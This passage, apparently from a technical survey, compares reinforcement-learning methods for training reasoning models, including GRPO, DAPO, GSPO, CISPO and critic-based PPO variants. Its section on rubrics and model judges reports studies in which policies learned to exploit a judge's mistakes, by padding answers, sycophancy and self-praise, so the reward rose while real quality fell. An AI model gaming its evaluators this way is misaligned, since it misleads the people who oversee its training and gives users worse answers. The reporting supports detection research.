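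Small groups offer one explanation. When the policy rarely solves a problem, most groups contain no correct completion to reinforce, while updates on other problems keep changing the policy. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that GRPO loses the ability to solve these problems, and that keeping the policy near its starting distribution on them preserves the rare correct solutions. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) gives a more general explanation, modeling a policy as a mixture of strategies shared by all prompts. It proves that once the strategies have become specialized, any update that raises pass@1 must make some prompt harder to solve. The proof doesn't establish how large the loss is, and Yang's results suggest that it can be small.

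*What Outcome RL Buys* (Shan Yang, 2026) compared 20 released RLVR models with the reasoning models they started from. It divided each change in accuracy into three parts: finishing within the token limit, being right more often after finishing, and solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts. Under limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing accounted for 82% of the change, and the starting models closed most of that gap by themselves when given more tokens. When the starting model already had enough tokens, the gain came mainly from being right more often.

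Newly solved problems added at most 2.1 points on any of four test sets. The gain was this small even though eight attempts is a lenient threshold for calling a problem new, because a model that solves a problem 5% of the time fails all eight attempts 66% of the time. Of 144 physics problems that only an RLVR model had solved, just 3.5% held up when Shan Yang sampled again or read the solutions.

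The best counterexample comes from a less familiar task, writing formal specifications, which state precisely what a program must do. *AuXSpec* (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model for this task. After RLVR, the model solved 96.3% of about 300 problems within 256 attempts, compared with 85.7% for its supervised starting model. It solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and failed on only one that the starting model solved. More attempts might close some of this gap, which narrowed from 13.0 to 10.6 points between 128 and 256 attempts. But the starting model solved fewer problems in 256 attempts than the RLVR model did in eight.

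Competition mathematics may therefore be a poor place to look for new abilities, since pretraining already covers it well. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also reports training a model to solve problems that the starting model could not, by ordering the training problems so that the model begins to produce correct completions for hard ones. Yue and colleagues seem right about what RLVR usually does but wrong to treat the starting model's abilities as a limit. These studies tested models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about much larger ones.

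Whether the ability is new matters less to someone who asks a question only once. If training raises the model's success rate on a problem from 1% to 80%, the problem is solved for practical purposes. A lost solution matters most to someone who can run hundreds of attempts and has a verifier to pick out the correct one.

### Gains from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Rulin Shao, Shuyue Stella Li and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved even when trained with rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness. Rewarding correct answers raised its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 29.1 points. Rewarding a particular wrong answer raised it by 24.1 points, rewarding completions at random by 21.4, and rewarding only the format by 13.8.

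*Spurious Rewards* reports that GRPO can improve Qwen2.5-Math's performance in mathematics even with random rewards, which give every completion an expected advantage of zero. The paper attributes this to clipping. If a token has a probability of 0.9 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, the upper limit is 1.08, which no probability can reach, and the lower limit is 0.72. Clipping can therefore stop a decrease but never an increase. For a token with a probability of 0.01, clipping can stop a change in either direction. Over many random updates, the policy does more of what it already tended to do. Qwen2.5-Math already tended to reason by writing program code, which helps with mathematics. The effect requires several gradient steps per batch, because clipping does nothing on the first.

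Others dispute the explanation:

- *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) blames contamination. If Qwen's training data included the benchmark's problems, almost any further training might help it to recall the answers.
- *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that random rewards with clipping mainly change how varied the policy's choices are. Its training problems don't appear among Qwen2.5-Math's listed sources, which counts against contamination of the training set, at least.
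- *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines the network's layers and concludes that spurious rewards activate memorized answers. But it treats every question that changes from wrong to right as leaked, which assumes much of what it sets out to show.
- Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object that several papers on RLVR, including this one, started from scores that were too low. A better prompt would have raised the untrained model's score at no cost, so part of the reported gain may only be recovery from a bad prompt.

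These explanations can all be partly true. Rulin Shao and colleagues found that spurious rewards often failed to help Llama 3 and OLMo 2, and Lambert, a co-author, notes in *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* that most papers on whether RLVR works used Qwen 2.5 models. Whichever explanations hold, a team that tests a new reward needs to try it on a second model family and compare the results with those from random rewards and from a well-prompted starting model. RLHF users had never had much reason to run the comparison with random rewards.

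### Rubrics and model judges

A program can't check a condolence letter or a piece of medical advice. To use reinforcement learning on such tasks, many teams now write a rubric for each prompt, which is a list of weighted criteria, and have a language model judge whether a completion meets each one. The reward is the total weight of the desired criteria met and the faults avoided, divided by the total weight of all the criteria, ignoring minus signs. For example, a rubric for advice on a minor burn might have three criteria: "recommends cool running water" (weight 5), "says when to see a doctor" (weight 3) and "recommends butter" (weight −4, a fault to avoid). An answer that recommends water, doesn't mention doctors and avoids butter earns (5 + 4)/12 = 0.75.

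A rubric is easier to inspect than a reward model, but a model's judgment again decides the reward. If eight answers should all score 0.75 and the judge wrongly credits one of them with containing the advice about doctors, GRPO gives that answer an advantage of +2.65. Because the rewards in the group would otherwise be equal, the whole update comes from the judge's mistake.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compares the effects of training with a weak judge and a strong one. The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with each judge on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts. A panel of three frontier models, which played no part in training, graded the same answers against the same rubrics. At regular checkpoints, the researchers calculated the weighted share of the training judge's newly credited criteria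 that all three panel models rejected.

| | Weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) | Strong judge (GPT-OSS-120B) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medical / science | 82.9% / 75.8% | 92.1% / 92.1% |
| New credits that the panel rejected, medical | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21% throughout |
| New credits that the panel rejected, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28% throughout |
| Best score on HealthBench, a separate medical test | 0.293, at step 200 | 0.316, at the end |

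The high starting values for the weak judge partly reflect ordinary noise, since a judge that grades inconsistently will often give new credit by mistake. The rise from those values is better evidence that the policy was learning to exploit the judge. With the weak judge, the training reward kept climbing after the panel's scores had leveled off, and by step 450 the model had lost a quarter of its gain on HealthBench. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, did no better on the medical prompts.

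The two judges made the same kinds of mistakes, though the weak one made about seven times as many. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, inferred statements that the answer didn't contain, or accepted text on roughly the right topic. Splitting compound criteria into separate ones might prevent some mistakes of the first kind, which made up 36% of the total.

A better judge didn't make up for gaps in the rubrics. Even when the model was trained with the strong judge, frontier models preferred it to the original only if they graded with the rubric. Those that graded without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Most of the rubrics' criteria rewarded including some piece of information, so adding material reliably raised the score.

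PPO users would have recognized this problem from reward models that favored long answers. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists sycophancy and self-praise as other ways to get a higher score from a judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks quality with a stronger judge that isn't used in training, for the same reason that earlier teams had people read samples.

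DeepSeek had applied much of this older knowledge to R1's helpfulness reward model. It had a language model compare each pair of answers four times, in random order, to cancel out any preference for the first or second position. It kept only pairs with a clear difference, and balanced the lengths of chosen and rejected answers. Teams that use rubrics need similar checks on their judges, and need to repeat them during training. Mahmoud and colleagues' weak judge agreed with the panel on most criteria at first, but its errors did the most damage once the policy had learned to exploit them.

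## Which parts of GRPO were soon changed, and why?

DeepSeek-R1 made GRPO famous, but teams that followed its published description often got worse results than DeepSeek. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reports that plain GRPO brought the pretrained model Qwen2.5-32B to 30% on AIME 2024, while DeepSeek had reached 47% with the same model. The researchers suspected that the R1 paper left out critical details. By summer 2025, researchers had proposed replacements for almost every term in GRPO's objective, and many had also dropped its KL penalty.

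### The standard deviation

In a group of eight answers, GRPO gives a correct answer an advantage of +2.65 if it is the only correct one, and +1 if four are correct. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Zichen Liu, Changyu Chen and colleagues (2025) call this a difficulty bias, because prompts that are almost always or almost never solved gain weight just because their rewards vary little. Their version, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), subtracts the mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the advantages in these two cases are +0.875 and +0.5.

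What a prompt contributes to training depends on the whole group. With right-or-wrong rewards, these factors set the size of its update:

| Correct out of 8 | GRPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 7 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 or 6 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

A group with one correct answer therefore has 66% of the weight of an evenly split group under GRPO, and 44% under Dr. GRPO. Both methods weight prompts unequally. With large groups, Dr. GRPO maximizes the success rate $p$, while GRPO maximizes $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, whose derivative is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. On that scale, raising a success rate from 1% to 11% counts 2.4 times as much as raising it from 45% to 55%.

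This is also a reason to keep the division, because a team that cares about problems its model rarely solves may want progress on them to count for more. However, GRPO gives the same extra weight to progress on problems the model usually solves, such as going from 89% to 99%. DAPO keeps the division, and *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, which is cited in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, defends it as a kind of adaptive gradient.

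Whether to divide by the standard deviation seems to matter mainly on easy problems. Zihe Liu, Jiashun Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems of different difficulty. On easy problems the rewards soon became nearly identical, so dividing by their standard deviation inflated the updates. Removing the division made training more stable there, but made little difference on hard problems. They got the best results by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which gives every prompt the same divisor.

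*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) compared dividing by the group's standard deviation, dividing by the batch's, and not dividing at all, and found similar performance. It used groups of 16, in which the standard deviation of right-or-wrong rewards is either zero or between 0.24 and 0.50, so dividing by it changes the relative weight of two prompts by at most a factor of about two.

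### The length of a completion

GRPO averages first over the tokens of each completion and then over the group. Suppose a group consists of a correct answer with 100 tokens and a wrong one with 900, with advantages of +1 and −1:

| Method of averaging | Each token, correct answer | Each token, wrong answer | Whole correct answer | Whole wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within each completion (GRPO) | +0.0050 | −0.0006 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
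| Over all tokens in the group (DAPO) | +0.0010 | −0.0010 | +0.1 | −0.9 |

A wrong answer of 100 tokens would get −0.0050 per token under GRPO, nine times the penalty of the long one. GRPO therefore favors short answers among the correct ones and long answers among the wrong ones. Zichen Liu and colleagues argue that this bias may explain part of the increase in the length of R1-Zero's completions, which many readers took as a sign of deeper reasoning.

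Dr. GRPO divides by the same constant for every completion, so each token in a group counts equally, as in DAPO. In a test on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, GRPO's completions kept getting longer after the reward had nearly stopped rising. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong answers much shorter, without losing accuracy.

The bias is older than GRPO. Zichen Liu and colleagues found it in the PPO code of five open-source projects, although PPO's formula doesn't contain it. They suspect that programmers got used to dividing by sequence length in pretraining, where it does no harm because every sequence has the same length.

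But when tokens are weighted equally, the wrong answer in the table affects the update nine times as much as the correct one. This became a problem for the Chinese company MiniMax when it raised the completion limit of its reasoning model M1 from 40,000 to 80,000 tokens. According to *MiniMax-M1* (2025), wrong answers lengthened faster than correct ones and reached the limit first. Large negative updates then accumulated in the last part of the completions, which turned into garbled text. MiniMax partly returned to averaging within each completion. It also stopped generating a completion once 3,000 consecutive tokens each had a probability above 0.99, a sign that the model was repeating itself.

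*Tricks or Traps?* reports that weighting tokens equally helps pretrained models, while averaging within each completion works better for models that have already been post-trained. But Khatri and colleagues started from a fine-tuned model and got the best results with DAPO's averaging.

### DAPO's other changes

Besides averaging over tokens, DAPO changes the clip, the choice of prompts and the treatment of long answers.

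DAPO changes the clip to counter a loss of variety. In early runs, the policy quickly put so much probability on one token at each step that some groups contained nearly identical completions. Part of the cause is PPO's upper limit of 1.2 on the probability ratio, which never restricts a likely token but keeps a token with a probability of 0.01 from rising past 0.012. DAPO raises this limit to 1.28. It leaves the lower limit at 0.8, because reducing it would let updates push the probabilities of rare tokens toward zero. A token that started at 0.01 and rose exactly to the upper limit in every batch would reach 0.5 in 16 batches instead of 22.

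*Tricks or Traps?* found that the higher limit helps only some models. It had little effect on pretrained models or made them worse, perhaps because clipping affected only about 0.3% of their tokens. Models that had already been post-trained improved. In one example, the old limit mostly clipped words that open a new line of reasoning, such as "therefore", "if" and "but", while the higher limit mostly clipped common words such as "is" and "the". The best setting was 1.32 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 1.28 for the 8-billion-parameter one, so DAPO's value isn't the best choice for every model.

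When every answer in a group is right or every answer is wrong, all the group's advantages are zero. DAPO's dynamic sampling discards these groups and keeps sampling until it has 512 prompts with mixed results. This requires more completions per step but fewer steps.

The last change concerns answers that the length limit cuts off. Treating them as wrong penalizes sound reasoning that needed more space. DAPO first left such answers out of the loss, then added a penalty that grows from 0 at 16,384 tokens to −1 at 20,480, so a correct answer with 18,432 tokens earns 0.5 instead of 1. *Tricks or Traps?* found that leaving out cut-off answers helped a lot with a limit of 8,000 tokens but much less with 20,000. At the higher limit, most of the cut-off answers were endless repetitions.

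DAPO's developers added the changes one after another:

| Version | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30% |
| Leave out answers that were cut off | 36% |
| Raise the upper clipping limit | 38% |
| Add the gradual length penalty | 41% |
| Average over tokens | 42% |
| Sample dynamically (full DAPO) | 50% |

The final score beats DeepSeek's 47% with half as many training steps, though the step count doesn't include the completions that DAPO discards. The table shows that the changes work in combination, but it is weaker evidence about each one, because the gain measured for a change depends on which changes were added before it, and AIME has only 30 problems a year. The developers kept the averaging over tokens more for stability than for its one-point gain.

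### Why GSPO and CISPO alter the probability ratio

GRPO's objective inherited PPO's probability ratio, which also weights each token's gradient. In 2025, two companies training mixture-of-experts models concluded that the ratio was breaking their runs. In these models, each layer contains many small networks (the experts), and a router sends each token to a few of them.

In such a model, a small change to the parameters can make the router pick different experts, and a token's probability can then jump. Chujie Zheng, Shixuan Liu and colleagues at Alibaba measured this on a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters and 48 layers in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025). After each gradient step, about 10% of the experts used for the same completion changed. The token ratios fluctuated so much that GRPO did not converge properly. Alibaba's first remedy, Routing Replay, records which experts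 the old policy used and makes the current policy use them again. This takes extra memory and communication, and may limit what the model can learn.

Their second remedy, Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), replaces the token ratios with one ratio for the whole completion:

$$s_i=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}$$

This is the geometric mean of the token ratios, so upward and downward jumps largely cancel. If a single token in a 10,000-token completion becomes ten times as probable, $s_i$ is only 1.0002. GSPO then clips whole completions, using a range of 0.9997 to 1.0004, so experience with setting $\varepsilon$ to 0.2 doesn't help in choosing this range. The range is less strict than it looks, because an $s_i$ of 1.0004 over 10,000 tokens makes the whole completion about 55 times as probable.

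MiniMax blamed the clip instead. M1 has 456 billion parameters and uses 45.9 billion for each token. Words such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck", at which the reasoning can take a new direction, had low probabilities in its pretrained model. The first gradient step on a batch often raised their ratios beyond the limit, so they had no influence on the other 15 steps. According to *MiniMax-M1*, DAPO's higher limit didn't help enough. MiniMax's algorithm, CISPO (Clipped IS-weight Policy Optimization), maximizes

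$$\frac{1}{\sum_i|y_i|}\sum_i\sum_t \mathrm{sg}\big[\min(\rho_{i,t},\,c)\big]\,A_i\,\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})$$

where sg means that the optimizer treats the weight in brackets as a constant, and $c$ is a cap. As long as the ratio stays within the limits, the gradient is the same as GRPO's, apart from the averaging. If a token with a positive advantage has become twice as probable, GRPO gives it no gradient, while CISPO with a cap of 1.5 gives it a weight of 1.5. On Qwen2.5-32B, CISPO matched DAPO's AIME score in half as many steps. MiniMax was still using a version of it for the models in *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026).

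The two remedies contradict each other. CISPO keeps the token ratios and never drops a token, whereas GSPO abandons those ratios and clips about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO does. Yet in tests by Khatri and colleagues, both did much better than DAPO's loss, with CISPO slightly ahead late in training. Neither CISPO nor GSPO removes individual tokens from a completion while training on the rest.

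The argument for GSPO is also weaker than its results. Chujie Zheng and colleagues object that GRPO has only one sample at each token position, so its ratios add noise rather than correct anything. But noise from single samples averages out over a large batch. GSPO's ratio isn't an exact correction either, which would use the ratio of the completions' probabilities without the root. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) tested a Qwen3 model of the same size without GSPO's ratio as a weight but with its clipping. The learning curves mostly overlapped, so most of GSPO's benefit probably comes from the clipping. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) adds that GSPO's narrow range can hold back learning, and that a single ratio hides differences between tokens.

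### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

In large systems, the probability ratios are not all 1 on the first gradient step after sampling, even though they should be, because a fast inference program such as vLLM or SGLang generates the completions and a separate program such as Megatron or FSDP computes the gradients. The two programs perform the same calculation in a different order and sometimes at a different precision, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token even with identical parameters. In a mixture-of-experts model, a tiny difference can also send a token to different experts.

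M1's reward didn't rise until MiniMax traced most of the discrepancy to the output layer and computed that layer with 32-bit numbers in both programs. The correlation between the two programs' probabilities then rose from about 0.9 to 0.99. MiniMax had not seen the problem in smaller models that used standard attention and no experts.

*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the mismatch ratio from the update ratio. Suppose the sampler gives a token a probability of 0.10, the trainer gives it 0.12 with the same parameters, and after some gradient steps the trainer gives it 0.15. The mismatch ratio is 0.12/0.10 = 1.2, and the update ratio is 0.15/0.12 = 1.25. Code that divides the trainer's latest probability by the sampler's gets 1.5 and clips the token at DAPO's limit of 1.28, although the update changed its probability by a factor of only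 1.25. Having the trainer recompute the old probabilities makes clipping work as intended but leaves the mismatch uncorrected. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) also argues that ordinary clipping can't remove noise from the mismatch.

The common correction is truncated importance sampling, which multiplies a token's gradient by the mismatch ratio, up to a cap. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives 2 as the typical cap. With that cap, a token with a probability of 0.03 in the trainer and 0.01 in the sampler gets a weight of 2 instead of 3. A stricter version, masked importance sampling, drops such a token.

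Neither version corrects for the text before the token, which also came from the sampler. Correcting for the whole completion would be exact but very noisy. If each token's log-probability is off by about 0.01 at random, the probability of a 10,000-token completion is typically off by a factor of 2.7.

Other remedies reduce the mismatch itself. *FP8-RL* (2026) lists software that makes the two programs' results identical bit for bit, and a form of Routing Replay that copies the sampler's choice of experts into the trainer. It also cites evidence that the usual 16-bit format, BF16, is a root cause, and that using the more precise FP16 in both programs greatly reduces the mismatch. Chujie Zheng and colleagues expect GSPO to tolerate the mismatch, because small errors average out over a completion.

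### Stale rollouts and older remedies

A second gap between the sampler and the trainer is deliberate. If training waits for every completion in a batch, most processors sit idle while the longest completions finish. Asynchronous systems run the two programs at the same time, so the completions come from a policy that is several updates old. In most of Khatri and colleagues' runs, 64 processors generated completions while 16 trained the policy.

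They compared two ways of organizing this. In one, the policy generates a large batch and the trainer takes several gradient steps on it. In the other, PipelineRL, the sampler receives new parameters after every step and continues its unfinished completions with them. Both reached similar final performance, but PipelineRL used much less computation. Letting the trainer run up to eight steps ahead of the sampler worked best.

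Too large a gap between the sampler and the trainer can destabilize training. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) points to evidence that sudden jumps in this gap contribute to collapse under GRPO, and it proposes a new training objective designed for data from older versions of the model.

Much of this work applies older off-policy ideas. PPO's ratio already corrected for data from an earlier policy. Khatri and colleagues describe CISPO as the basic policy gradient combined with truncated importance sampling, for which they cite a 2008 statistics paper. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites IMPALA, an earlier reinforcement-learning system. In IMPALA, many actors collected data for a separate learner, and importance weights corrected for the delay. But earlier off-policy methods did little to address two programs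 that give different results with the same parameters, or routers that change their choice of experts.

This also limits where the advice in *Back to Basics* to switch off clipping applies. Ahmadian and colleagues could do so because they took only two gradient steps on fresh completions. Teams that train on completions generated eight updates earlier need some way to limit or reweight them.

### Which changes matter most?

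Most of these methods first appeared in papers by their inventors, with different models and data. Khatri and colleagues spent over 400,000 GPU-hours comparing them in one setup, mainly on mathematics with an 8-billion-parameter model. They fitted each run's success rate on held-out problems with a curve:

$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $C$ is the computation spent, $R_0$ is the starting success rate, and $A$ is the ceiling the run approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computation at which the run has made half its total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises.

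Choosing a method from a short test can be a mistake, because the method that improves faster may have a lower ceiling. In a made-up example, two methods start at 0.20 with $B=1.5$. The first has a ceiling of 0.55 and makes half its gain by 1,000 GPU-hours. The second has a ceiling of 0.65 but takes 3,000 GPU-hours to make half its gain. After 1,000 GPU-hours the first leads 0.38 to 0.27, but after 16,000 the second leads 0.62 to 0.54.

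One study started from a baseline close to GRPO, with DAPO's clipping limits and no KL penalty, and changed one part at a time. The type of loss and the precision of the output layer made the largest differences. Computing the output layer with 32-bit numbers raised the performance ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, far more than the 0.02 margin of error. Leaving out groups with identical rewards also helped, as did permanently dropping any prompt that the policy solved at least 90% of the time.

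They combined the best options into a recipe called ScaleRL, then undid each choice in turn. Almost none of these reversals changed the ceiling. Going back to DAPO's loss mainly slowed training, lowering $B$ from 2.01 to 1.77. The repairs' benefits evidently overlap. For instance, the 32-bit output layer mattered much less once CISPO replaced DAPO's loss, though it helped again on a larger mixture-of-experts model. A team that already has a stable recipe will therefore probably gain less from the next repair than its paper reports.

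The recipe's main advantage may be that its results are predictable. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run closely matched its progress up to 100,000. But the comparison omits dynamic sampling from DAPO on the grounds that it works much like a larger batch, even though it added the most points in DAPO's own table. The ceilings also apply to problems similar to the training data, so they are weaker evidence of performance on other tasks.

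Batch size and the limit on completion length mattered as much as the algorithms. With larger batches, models learned more slowly at first but reached a higher ceiling, and they didn't stagnate on other benchmarks as they did with small batches. Raising the limit on completions from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens also slowed early progress and raised the ceiling. When the batch size was fixed, using fewer prompts with more completions each made almost no difference for groups of 8 to 32 completions. Khatri and colleagues expect that this could change with much larger batches, and *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) examines how best to scale the computation spent on sampling.

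*Tricks or Traps?* argues for simplicity. Its method, Lite PPO, has no critic and adds only two techniques to PPO's clipped loss. It computes advantages using the group's mean reward and the batch's standard deviation, and it averages the loss over tokens. Lite PPO outperformed GRPO and DAPO on average across six mathematics benchmarks. However, the models tested had at most 8 billion parameters and did not use a mixture-of-experts architecture, so they were unlikely to show the problems that led to GSPO and CISPO.

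### Distillation on the policy's own completions

Even with these repairs, GRPO gives every token in a completion the same advantage. On-policy distillation gives each token its own training signal by using a stronger model as a teacher. The policy samples a completion as in GRPO, and the teacher computes its own probability for each token. Training then reduces the KL divergence from the policy to the teacher, which amounts to using the KL penalty alone, with the teacher as the reference model.

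In the wrong answer "10 × 6 is 60 and 7 × 6 is 48, so 108", if the policy gives "48" a probability of 0.3 and the teacher gives it 0.001, that token gets a signal of $\log(0.001/0.3)=-5.7$. Tokens on which the two models agree, including those in the correct first step, get a signal of about zero. The method also works when all eight completions in a group are wrong, and it needs no verifier. But it needs a better model as the teacher, preferably one with the same tokenizer, and a team training the strongest model available may not have one.

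By 2026 developers were using distillation alongside reinforcement learning. In *JoyInside-VLM-Agent* (2026), a model first learns from separate teachers for text and images, then goes through reinforcement learning. Its developers chose this order because of evidence that distillation can improve the later stage even when it barely raises accuracy by itself. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) cites the technical report on Nemotron-Cascade 2, whose title names both methods. In such recipes distillation passes on some known skills in place of reinforcement learning, but a team still needs GRPO or a similar algorithm where it has a verifier and no teacher. According to the title of a paper listed in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026), distillation also teaches new skills but not new knowledge.

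## Did GRPO make knowledge about critics obsolete?

A critic can judge individual tokens, as the teacher does in on-policy distillation, but it doesn't have to be a stronger model. Yet most open-source projects had given up critics by 2025. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual reasons: training without a critic takes less memory, is simpler to program and doesn't depend on unreliable predictions. The unreliability seemed especially serious for reasoning models, because the critic has to predict the outcome of a completion thousands of tokens before it ends. But much of it came from how teams trained their critics.

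### Why PPO failed on long reasoning

When researchers at ByteDance applied ordinary PPO to Qwen2.5-32B with a verifier, completions soon became much shorter and accuracy on AIME problems fell. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, traced the failure to two habits from RLHF. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer.)

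Practitioners often initialized the critic from a reward model, which can score unfinished text much lower than finished text, as in Huang and colleagues' example. The critic then starts out predicting higher rewards as a completion goes on, whether or not the reasoning is good. Suppose its predictions rise evenly from −5 to 0 over 1,000 tokens, or 0.005 per token. With $\lambda=0.95$, this rise gives the first tokens an advantage of about +0.10, but a token ten places from the end only about +0.04. Training therefore reinforces early tokens more than late ones, and the policy's answers get shorter.

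The other habit was to train the critic with $\lambda=0.95$. The critic learns from a target that mixes the actual reward with its previous predictions, and $\lambda$ sets the proportions. At 0.95, the final reward has a weight of about $5\times10^{-23}$ in the target for a token 1,000 places earlier, so the critic learns what to predict for early tokens almost entirely from its own predictions.

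Yuan and colleagues' version, VC-PPO, trains the critic on completions from the frozen starting policy before reinforcement learning begins. It also uses separate values of $\lambda$. The critic gets $\lambda=1$, so it learns directly from the final reward, while the policy keeps a lower value to reduce noise. With completions limited to 8,000 tokens, the AIME scores were:

| Method | AIME accuracy |
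|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6% |
| GRPO | 35.8% |
| VC-PPO, policy $\lambda=0.9$ | 34.3% |
| VC-PPO, policy $\lambda=0.95$ | 41.3% |
| VC-PPO, policy $\lambda=0.99$ | 41.9% |
| VC-PPO, policy $\lambda=1$ | 29.4% |

These results may also explain why Ahmadian and colleagues saw the reward fall whenever they lowered $\lambda$. If both calculations use the same $\lambda$, lowering it helps the policy but harms the critic.

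How long the critic was pretrained also mattered. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, the policy scored 20.6% with a critic pretrained for 50 steps, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. Yuan and colleagues suspect that longer pretraining overfits the critic.

With a 16,000-token limit, VC-PPO reached 48.8% and the original GRPO 38.9%, though the two were nearly equal on science questions and programming. DAPO, a repaired GRPO that also has no critic, later reached 50% from the same pretrained model, so the repaired versions of PPO and GRPO performed about equally well.

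Some of the same researchers went on to develop VAPO (2025), which makes the policy's $\lambda$ depend on the completion's length $L$:

$$\lambda=1-\frac{1}{\alpha L}$$

At $\alpha=0.5$, $\lambda$ is 0.998 for a completion of 1,000 tokens and 0.9998 for one of 10,000. In both cases the final reward keeps about 14% of its weight at the first token. If $\lambda$ were fixed at 0.998, that weight would fall to two billionths in the longer completion. Wei and colleagues count VAPO among several critic-based methods with strong reported results against GRPO. Another is Open-Reasoner-Zero (2025), an open-source project that applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model.

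### What long tasks do to a group

So a team could use either method on mathematics problems. Teams training agents that work for hours had a stronger reason to want a critic, because GRPO needs several complete attempts at the same task.

Those attempts take a lot of computing time. An agent repairing a software project alternates between writing commands and reading their output, and the coding experiments in *Li²SAO* (2026) allow up to 300 such turns and one hour per attempt. In a similar experiment in *PEARL* (2026), rollouts took 81.8% of the running time even though they ran on four times as many processors as training did.

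The attempts also finish at different times, and GRPO can't compute any advantages until the whole group is done. If 5% of attempts take an hour and the rest take ten minutes, 34% of groups of eight contain at least one slow attempt, as do 56% of groups of 16. In asynchronous training, the policy keeps changing while the finished attempts wait, so they are out of date by the time the optimizer uses them.

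Finally, an attempt may outgrow the model's context window, the amount of text it can read at once. Agent software then compresses the earlier text and continues, which splits the attempt into several pieces for training. Suppose one attempt succeeds in a single piece and another fails after five pieces. The average reward is 0.5 per attempt but 0.17 per piece, and the later pieces begin with different texts, so they no longer answer the same prompt. A critic doesn't need an average, because it predicts the reward from whatever text a piece begins with.

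### Z.ai's return to a critic

These difficulties led Z.ai to train GLM-5.2 with PPO. Hou and colleagues describe the algorithm Z.ai used, Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization (SAO). The model has 750 billion parameters, of which it uses 40 billion for each token, and it can read up to a million tokens, five times as many as GLM-5. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.2 specifically on long jobs such as deep research and complex debugging.

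SAO samples one attempt per prompt and sends it to the trainer as soon as it finishes. The policy may change several times during the attempt, so SAO divides each token's current probability by the one the sampler recorded, without tracking which version of the policy produced the token. If this ratio falls outside a set range, from 0.7 to 6 in the mathematics experiments, the token gets no gradient. PPO's clip is less strict. It would still raise the probability of a token with a positive advantage whose ratio had dropped to 0.5, while SAO ignores that token.

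With only one attempt per prompt, the baseline has to come from the critic, and most of the method consists of ways to train it:

- It learns from far more pretraining data than in earlier recipes.
- It gets two updates for each batch, while the policy gets one, so that it can keep up with the policy.
- Its attention layers stay frozen, because they caused most of the instability in its training.
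- The advantage calculation skips the text that tools return. It connects the last token of one command directly to the first token of the next, since the policy didn't write anything in between.

Hou and colleagues started from Qwen3-30B-A3B, fine-tuned for the mathematics tests to use Python while it reasons. The fine-tuned model is the starting point in the first four rows below, and the original model in the last:

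| Benchmark | Starting model | GRPO | GRPO with SAO's clipping | SAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 80.4% | 84.2% | 93.5% | 97.3% |
| BeyondAIME | 53.3% | 54.8% | 70.8% | 74.8% |
| HMMT, November 2025 | 75.2% | 76.0% | 84.0% | 88.3% |
| IMOAnswerBench | 53.3% | 55.8% | 70.0% | 74.0% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 23.0% | not reported | 27.0% | 29.8% |

Most of SAO's lead over plain GRPO comes from the clipping. Plain GRPO's training collapsed after about 160 steps, and the table gives its last scores before the collapse. SAO beat the clipped version of GRPO, which is the fairer comparison, by about four points in mathematics and 2.8 in software repair. That gap appeared only after about 400 steps. The scores average repeated evaluations, not repeated training runs, so they don't show how much results would vary from one training run to another.

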